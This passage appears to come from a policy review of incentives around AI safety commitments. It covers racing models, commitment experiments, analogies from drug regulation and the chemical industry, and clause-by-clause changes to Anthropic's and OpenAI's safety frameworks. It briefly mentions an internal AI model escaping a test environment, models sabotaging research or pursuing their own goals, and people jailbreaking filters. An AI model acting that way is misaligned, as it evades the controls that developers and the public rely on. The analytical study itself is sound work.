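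Pacing passes the test at the same cutoff, a hazard of 0.05. If one firm starts to race, its rival sees this immediately and races too. The first firm never builds a real lead, so it gets the payoff from joint racing, which is lower than the payoff from pacing whenever the hazard is above 0.05. Below 0.05, the joint racing payoff is higher, and a firm can guarantee itself at least that much by racing forever, whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing is impossible.

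Racing has a different cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 in the example. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, right at the threshold, and its rival will race regardless. Slowing to speed *g* for a while avoids the hazard *λ* but gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. When both firms slow down, each recovers some of this growth because its rival also advances less, but a firm that slows down alone recovers none. It will therefore keep racing unless the hazard is above 0.15. If the firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't even reduce the risk, because the rival advances the frontier anyway.

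Between 0.05 and 0.15, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but if each expects the other to race, they race. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the hazard rises steadily above the threshold. A leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns 0.3396 times its initial annual profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The loss is small, but slowing down provides only a short period of safety.

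Some executives have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange to motivate an earlier model. The exchange is weak evidence that the companies are in the middle region, because saying that one would join a hypothetical pause doesn't commit a company to anything.

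Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 is then enough to rule out the racing profile. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does greater patience if the hazard grows with distance.

### A lead that rivals can't see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. To allow for internal deployment, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and releasing it. Rivals can't see the model, and it creates no profit or risk, until it is released.

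Now a firm that secretly speeds up gets a head start. Its rival learns of this only when the first faster model comes out, and the rival's response then takes another *L* years to reach the market. In the meantime the cheat's products pull ahead, and it ends up with a permanent lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

With a hazard of 0.10 and the other numbers as before, the payoff from cheating, counted from that first release, is

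10 − 5*e*^(−0.1*L*)

With no lag this is 5, the same as joint racing. It reaches 6.67, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 4.05 years, and at longer lags pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is only 0.06, that limit falls to about eight months. If the hazard is 0.15 or more, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because racing is unattractive even with a lead. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

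This conflicts with pre-release testing, because outside testers often need more time. In the model, a longer gap makes cheating more rewarding unless rivals can see inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could report on internal progress. Rivals would then learn about it sooner, without the tests being shortened. The assumption that unreleased AI models pose no risk is also doubtful, because an internal model can escape a test environment or help its developer build a more dangerous successor.

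*Racing to Ruin* gives a more pessimistic picture of secrecy. In its model, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. More transparency doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, faster detection can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough.

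### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

The firms in these two models never sign an agreement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies teams that can choose whether to make a promise. Two teams race for a large prize over many rounds. A safe team pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1. An unsafe team has probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has won.

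If the prize is much larger than the profits along the way, the outcome depends on two cutoffs for *p*, the probability that an unsafe team loses its winnings. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better than two safe teams when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. Each team's own incentive to be unsafe is stronger, because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe team wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Safety therefore prevails without outside help only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, the value used for most of the results, the cutoffs are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the teams would be better off if both were safe, but they tend towards unsafe development.

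In this evolutionary model, a population of 100 players gradually copies the strategies that earn the most, rather than calculating the best one. Before a race, two teams can agree to develop safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept. A team that declines is free to take risks. If a team accepts and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A partner that punishes may slow itself down too.

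Han and colleagues compare this with punishing every unsafe team. If punishment slows the punished team a lot and the punisher only a little, blanket punishment suppresses risk-taking even when the risk is low enough that both teams would gain from it. With voluntary agreements, teams in low-risk races openly decline to commit. At many intermediate levels of risk, the most common strategy is to commit, keep the promise and punish cheats, but to develop unsafely if the other team won't sign. At high risk, teams are safe without any agreement. The results are similar when an institution punishes the cheats. When punishing slows a team as much as it slows the cheat, some teams that sign and cheat survive.

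Like reputation, these sanctions work only if others notice a violation, and in this model partners see each unsafe choice and can punish it in the next round. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders. An unsafe team's disaster destroys only its own winnings, so the finding that risk-taking is sometimes best for everyone means only that it is sometimes best for the racers. The value of an honest refusal does carry over, because a developer that openly declines to promise a strict filter at least lets its rivals and customers know what to expect.

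### When a weak safety rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement can leave a product less safe than no requirement. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety. A specialist company then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

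In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over how to split the revenue, but an equal split simplifies the arithmetic.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
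| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 can backfire even though the product would have reached 0.50 without it. The specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything, and it will do so as long as it makes some profit. The developer can therefore stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to pay for all of it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum slightly below the unregulated level backfires for every split that gives both companies a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

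The last row of the table shows regulation working as a commitment device. Both companies earn more than they would without rules, and the product is twice as safe. A verbal agreement wouldn't achieve this. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with a profit of 0.125. The developer would foresee this and never invest that much. A binding minimum on both companies keeps the specialist from adding less, so they might even lobby for it.

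The mechanism is plausible wherever a developer can rely on someone else to meet a legal standard. But total safety falls very little in this example, and the model assumes that customers pay for safety. That assumption fits a hospital buying a screening tool better than it fits customers of a biology filter, who mostly notice the false positives. The commitment result also requires a regulator that can measure safety and enforce the minimum.

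The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show the effects of competition between developers, and other models give conflicting results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sketches a market in which several providers sell to other businesses, and suggests that more competition would lower the providers' fees but leave their investment in safety unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence first. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. In the same model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. The results may differ because a prize for arriving first gives firms a reason, absent from ordinary competition for customers, to take resources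 away from safety.

### Dividing computing power between research, safety and customers

Safety work also competes for computing power inside a company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the lab puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months.

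Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less hazardous. A regulator chooses the division between safety and capability work that minimises the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months.

More computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but delays the end of research, when its chips become available to customers. The better source depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of the computing power, it is better to take it from them now. Otherwise, some should come from research too. If research already uses more than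 64%, it is the better source even if customers could use all the chips it frees. Gan points to company accounts from 2026 in which at least 73% of one leading lab's spending on computing power was for purposes other than serving paying customers.

Under these limits, moving customers' computing power into safety, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The results show how much a given reallocation would reduce the risk if such judgments were right; they are not forecasts.

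The lab in this model has no interests of its own and does what the regulator tells it. Its rivals are represented only by the 12-month deadline. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three competing labs into the same setting. Each lab bears only part of the hazard that its speed creates, but gains the full advantage of arriving earlier. When every lab's safety share is raised from 5% to 25%, the labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but a common limit on research with the same safety share would cut it to 4%. If a single lab slows to the pace best for all three, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

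Better safety research makes labs race faster in Gan's model, whereas faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The models differ in what safety work does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises a threshold below which there is no danger, so firms can wait safely below it. In Gan's, it reduces the hazard at every level, so another month of delay removes less of it. Which model is more accurate probably depends on the risk. A filter that reliably blocked every dangerous biology question would create something like a safe threshold, but a filter that people can get around with enough effort only makes harm less likely.

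A safety promise can also fail because it was impossible to keep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit delays to 12 months. In the worked example, the final model's hazard without protection is about 57 times the cap. To meet the cap, safety research would have to halve that hazard almost six times within 30 months, or about once every five months. The regulator can guarantee both promises only if it knows that safety research will be at least this productive.

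### Safeguards that cannot be loosened

The safety threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* rises at a rate that neither firm can change, and it never falls. A firm's capabilities can outrun its safeguards, but the firm can't weaken those safeguards. The model therefore explains why firms develop too fast, but not why one would loosen a filter it already had. Both firms also share the same threshold, so the model can't describe a company whose filters are worse than its rival's.

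The other models let someone choose how safe to be, but they also leave out loosening, such as a developer releasing an AI system with a strict filter and relaxing the filter a month later. In Han and colleagues' model, a team that breaks an agreement intended to break it from the start. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each company invests once, and the specialist can add to the developer's safety work but not undo it. In the main version of Gan's model, safety knowledge never declines.

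A rough extension of the flat-hazard example suggests why this gap matters. Suppose two firms are pacing exactly at the threshold, each with a payoff of 6.67. One loosens a filter, which raises its profits by 10% but creates a hazard of 0.01 a year for both. If its rival doesn't react, its payoff becomes 1.1/(0.15 + 0.01), or 6.88, so it gains while keeping to the agreed speed. The rival's payoff falls to 6.25, and their combined payoff falls too.

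## Experiments and deadline studies from outside AI

The models so far assume that people act on calculated self-interest and expect others to do the same. Real people may be more honest or more trusting than that, and economists have tested whether they are by paying volunteers to play the games.

### The peasant and the dictator

*Commitment Versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, 1995) uses a two-player game. The peasant decides how many of her beans to eat and how many to plant, and the dictator taxes the harvest. Suppose the peasant has beans worth 50 cents and planting doubles them. If she plants them all and the tax is 50%, each player gets 50 cents, so she does as well as if she had eaten the beans. But once the beans are planted, the dictator does best by taking the whole dollar. A peasant who expects this eats all her beans, and the dictator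 gets nothing.

In the commitment treatment, the dictator fixed the tax before the peasant planted, while in the discretion treatment the dictator chose it afterwards. Van Huyck and colleagues found that commitment significantly raised efficiency, meaning that players captured more of the possible gains. They also examined fairness and trust as possible explanations for some behaviour that departed from the theory.

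In a follow-up from 2001, the same two people played together repeatedly, with a five-in-six chance of another round each time. That chance works like a discount factor of 0.83. If planted beans grow by a proportion *r* and a full harvest is worth $1, the highest tax a peasant should accept is *r*/(1 + *r*). A dictator who sticks to it earns that amount every round, while one who takes everything earns $1 once and then nothing, if the peasant never plants again. Honesty therefore pays when

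*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *r*),

which a discount factor of 0.83 satisfies whenever beans grow by at least 20%. The actual results fell between those for commitment and discretion. Duffy and Heinemann (2021), in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, describe reputation in that study as an imperfect substitute for commitment, and report that efficiency was higher when planting was more profitable.

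The dictator resembles a developer that has already won customers' trust and can now loosen its filter. The main difference is that a peasant sees the tax and pays it herself, whereas a looser filter mostly harms people other than the customers.

### Reputation, announcements and transparency

Duffy and Heinemann ran their own experiment on Barro and Gordon's game of surprise inflation. One student played the central bank and four others forecast inflation. The instructions described the task as moving water between two containers, so that nobody would react to a word like "unemployment". The bank saw the average forecast before it acted, except under commitment. The chance of another round was again five in six, which in theory was high enough for concern about reputation to sustain the efficient outcome.

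The bank's target for inflation was 40. If reputation had no effect at all, theory predicted an average of 80.

| Treatment | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| Bank commits before the forecasts | 45.1 |
| Bank has discretion | 74.8 |
| Discretion, with a non-binding announcement | 69.4 |
| Discretion, with the bank's choice revealed afterwards | 78.6 |
| Discretion, with both | 77.9 |
| Discretion, with economic shocks revealed in advance | 74.8 |
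| Discretion, with a committee of three as the bank | 66.8 |

These results complicate the earlier conclusion that reputation fails mainly because outsiders can't see what a developer does. Visibility may be necessary for reputation to work, but it wasn't enough here, since telling forecasters exactly what the bank had chosen did not bring inflation down. A game like this has many equilibria, and players reach the good one only if they expect it. The players also had little time to build trust, because each run lasted about six rounds on average and a new student usually took over the bank for the next run. An AI company lasts longer, so the experiment probably understates what reputation can do for it.

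Non-binding announcements helped the bank. Its payoffs were not significantly below those under commitment, but part of the gain came from misleading forecasters, who underestimated inflation by more than in the other treatments. The gains shrank as players became more experienced. An unenforced safety framework could similarly earn trust for a while without making the developer much more careful.

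An earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent (2003) was more encouraging. In three quarters of its sessions, policymakers without commitment reached roughly the efficient outcome, though some later moved away from it. Duffy and Heinemann attribute the difference to the fact that Arifovic and Sargent's policymakers chose without seeing the current forecast, so they couldn't deliberately surprise anyone. A developer usually knows whether customers and governments have granted it access before it decides whether to loosen a filter, so its position is closer to the less encouraging experiment.

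In Rogoff's model, firm commitments reduce flexibility, but Duffy and Heinemann did not find this trade-off. Unemployment was steadier under commitment than under discretion, because students with discretion reacted to shocks too weakly and inconsistently. It was steadiest under the committees, whose members kept the role for the whole session. This is some reason to think that an experienced safety team would use discretion better than a succession of newcomers, although only one of the eight committees came close to the efficient outcome.

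A partly reliable promise can also do harm. *Noisy commitments* describes a variant of the peasant–dictator game with two levels of reliability. Accurate commitments improved efficiency and noisy ones reduced it, although theory suggested that reliability would make no difference. The noise apparently led players to respond more randomly. If the same holds for AI safety frameworks, outsiders who can't tell when one applies may make worse decisions about whom to trust.

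There is also evidence that people keep promises because they gave their word. *Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) tested this against another explanation, that people don't want to disappoint someone who relies on the promise. In the experiment, some players dealt with a partner to whom somebody else had made the promise. These partners had higher expectations, but players were no more generous to them, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. This is good news about developers' promises as long as the people who made them are still in charge. New leaders inherit the expectations but never gave their word, and in that situation Vanberg found that expectations had no effect.

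No participant in these experiments had to build a safeguard and later decide whether to relax it. The payoffs were also small. Duffy and Heinemann's players took home at most $56.46, and a student who gives up a few dollars to be fair might behave differently with a company's revenue at stake.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug regulation offers evidence from real decisions with much higher stakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has agreed to timetables for deciding on new drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that, as of 2008, the agency had promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law required the FDA to meet the deadline, so this too was a promise, but anyone could easily see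 if the agency broke it.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the originally published figures, the pre-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn or given such warnings, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the analysis and the journal published a correction, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

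Even a strong association wouldn't prove that hurrying caused the problems, because difficult applications take longer and drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline may be riskier. But if that were the explanation, the drugs that took longest should have had at least as many safety problems, and KFF Health News reports that drugs given additional time and scrutiny had fewer. This favours the explanation that deadlines led reviewers to stop too soon, but doesn't prove it, because reviewers may have chosen which deadlines to miss. A higher rate of safety problems also doesn't prove that the deadlines did more harm than good, since patients benefit from getting a useful drug more than a year earlier.

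An AI launch date, like an FDA deadline, is more visible than the thoroughness of the review behind it, so an organisation under pressure will tend to protect the date. The pressure should be stronger for an AI developer, which judges its own product and profits from releasing it, than for the FDA, which doesn't earn revenue from the drugs it approves. A developer can also change a model on its servers much faster than a manufacturer can recall a drug. The drug study is relevant to controls that are incomplete at release, but not to whether anyone later loosens a control that worked.

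### A safety programme without penalties

The record of US chemical companies is more relevant to voluntary safety frameworks, because it can help show whether members of a scheme with no penalties behave any better than non-members. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, when public trust in the industry was falling after disasters such as the leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution continually but let each company decide by how much. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress with no outside check required, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

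King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant margin. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant. That test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, so it provides little evidence about the original members. The safer conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

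The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only by about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside pressure towards companies that hadn't joined. Membership could then make careful and careless companies look alike. A more innocent possibility is that members reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier at the start than they were.

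They contrast this with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another researcher had judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute had far fewer companies to oversee, government regulation limited competition between them, and a public regulator backed it. It twice gave its assessments to that regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

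Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the programme had replaced its codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reports that a federal document credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. He argues that effective schemes rely on outside pressure, such as a threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. So a weak voluntary scheme can improve once outsiders have measured its results.

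Many AI safety frameworks share the features that King and Lenox blamed, since companies write and assess the frameworks themselves. There are few leading AI developers, which makes them more like the nuclear industry, but they compete much harder than the nuclear companies did. The biggest difference is that King and Lenox had comparable data for testing the programme, because the law made every large factory report its emissions in the same form. Nobody publishes comparable catch rates for AI filters, so outsiders can't yet test safety frameworks in the same way. The study measured whether companies improved, so a member's slow progress is not evidence that it loosened anything.

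### Relaxing the rules after a quiet period

Controls can also weaken without anyone deciding to break a promise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers and engineers came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk, and slightly worse damage then seemed less alarming. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved were mostly following procedures, which had gradually come to allow damage that the design did not.

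An AI developer could drift in the same way if its staff found a few jailbreaks a month, saw no harm follow and began to regard that number as normal. The meaning of the safety framework would change even though its wording didn't. The developer would have less evidence than the shuttle engineers, who could inspect their seals after a flight, because a person who gets dangerous instructions past a filter doesn't report it. Unlike rubber seals, filters also face attackers who search for weaknesses and share them, so a filter with a steady record can fail suddenly.

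Complacency can set in even without such warning signs. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method of hazard analysis used in safety-critical industries. The method treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, and analysts use it to work out how each part of the arrangement that enforces those limits could fail. In one of their scenarios, people relax safety rules after a period without accidents because they mistake luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary. Competition, political pressure or new leadership may encourage this. Barrett and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that controls frequently degrade as organisations grow complacent. They recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes. They identified the AI scenario as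 a possibility through analysis and did not measure how often it happens.

A quiet period should reassure a developer less if accidents would be rare anyway. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that staff think the yearly chance of a serious incident is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. A year without one should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 52%, and five such years only to 62%. If the filter was on throughout, this evidence concerns the risk with the filter. Staff have learned almost nothing about what would happen without it, though they hear about its false positives every day.

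## Written safety rules compared version by version

Safety practices can drift while the written rules stay the same, as they did before the Challenger disaster. AI developers have also rewritten their rules, and because they publish each version, anyone can compare the texts clause by clause. A new clause is tighter if it requires more of the developer or applies in more situations, and looser if it requires less or applies in fewer. If a fair reader would already have understood the old text that way, the new clause is only clearer. Developers also move requirements elsewhere, such as into a list of recommendations, which loosens them unless they remain equally binding.

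### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has issued eight more versions since. The original sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk, including models that could substantially help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put a level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. It hadn't yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this was to include tests that would give early warning of ASL-4.

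Version 2.0, of October 2024, tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. It added a capability threshold for models that can speed up AI research. It also cut the frequency of full evaluations from every three months to every six, and dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold margin of computing power below each threshold. A model able to copy itself and survive on its own would now prompt more testing instead of stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that the three-month timetable had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that nobody could yet estimate the margin reliably.

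The same version replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement that the company make the case that a model is far enough below a threshold. This is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the company. But the company also judges whether its case is good enough, and outsiders can no longer hold it to the result of a fixed test.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) dropped the promise to define the next safety level in advance. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise is looser because a review can end without producing anything. When Claude Opus 4 became the first model with ASL-3 safeguards two months later, the policy named the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but didn't include the warning tests or describe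 the safeguards for that level. Obsolete accused the company of retreating quietly. The changelog recorded the change, but the summary on Anthropic's website left it out. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the company follows a set procedure for amendments. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

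### A security change eight days before a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made one change, to the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to all insiders whom a state had compromised. It took effect on May 14, 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22.

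Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore make little difference to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic cited no new evidence for it and could have made it when it revised the standard in October 2024. The timing suggests that the approaching release prompted the change.

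Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has described confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 security meant. Some staff thought it had to stop even a skilled engineer with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. His account is consistent with Anthropic reducing the requirement to what it could finish, though he doesn't give that as the motive. The policy also allowed interim measures when safeguards weren't ready, so Anthropic had an alternative to amending the standard or holding back the model, but using it would have meant conceding that the company had missed its own standard.

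### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, removed this commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy required the most capable models to have security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Version 3.0 lists this among the recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic no longer promises it.

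Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new texts for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They found that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in future but had not lowered any already in place. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation, and added the risk that a model sabotages the systems or research it works on.

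The new policy requires Anthropic to keep its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it developed for ASL-3. This promise is firm, but the minimum is low, since a company that has improved its filters could weaken them again and still meet it. The policy also promises equally or more robust measures over time, which would rule out such weakening if "over time" means at every point. A separate clause on changes to safeguards requires Anthropic to keep to the practices described in its published Risk Reports or else track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. Anthropic must also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The company may therefore loosen a filter first and explain afterwards, and reports can be up to six months apart.

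Those reports are the main addition. They must cover the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. If one of the company's main reasons for going ahead is that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

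The threshold for AI research has changed most often. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company judged on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming more difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. However, on the day it announced its judgment about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. The policy didn't require one for a model below the threshold, but at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 the company had separately promised such reports for all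 clearly more capable models.

Version 3.1 specified that the rate of progress itself has to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again by excluding cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose AI progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine each year. By Anthropic's definition, doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year, as much as two normal years. Now suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but this doesn't count under version 3.4 because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing progress, which a steady rate doesn't demonstrate.

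Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The exact wording of a threshold therefore mattered within days of the change.

| Version | Tighter | Looser | Clearer or moved |
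|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Fewer full evaluations; no fixed margin; wider exception for rivals' behaviour | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, not a kind of model |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
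| 2.2, May 2025 | None | More insiders excluded from the security standard | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; sabotage added | No commitment to pause; two kinds of weapon dropped | Security against states moved to recommendations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None, on Anthropic's reading | Meaning of doubled progress; freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None | None |
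| 3.3, May 2026 | Mixed | Mixed | New definition of help with novel weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Outside reviewers may divide a report between them |

The entry for version 3.3 is mixed because one change since 2025 makes the definition harder to meet and another makes it easier. In 2025, a model met the definition if it could substantially speed up an existing state weapons programme. Now it has to replace a scarce world-class specialist through the whole process, but the team it helps can be any well-funded group with recent doctoral graduates.

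More changes are likely. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update meant to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

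The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels and applied them to what a model can do before safeguards. In practice this is close to the old rule, since a dangerous model with good safeguards could pass under both, but the new wording makes it clearer that the decision depends on a judgment about safeguards. The list of risks changed more. OpenAI removed persuasion, leaving it to its usage policies and rules for model behavior. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects that have no thresholds, and set separate thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rewrote the framework again in 2026.

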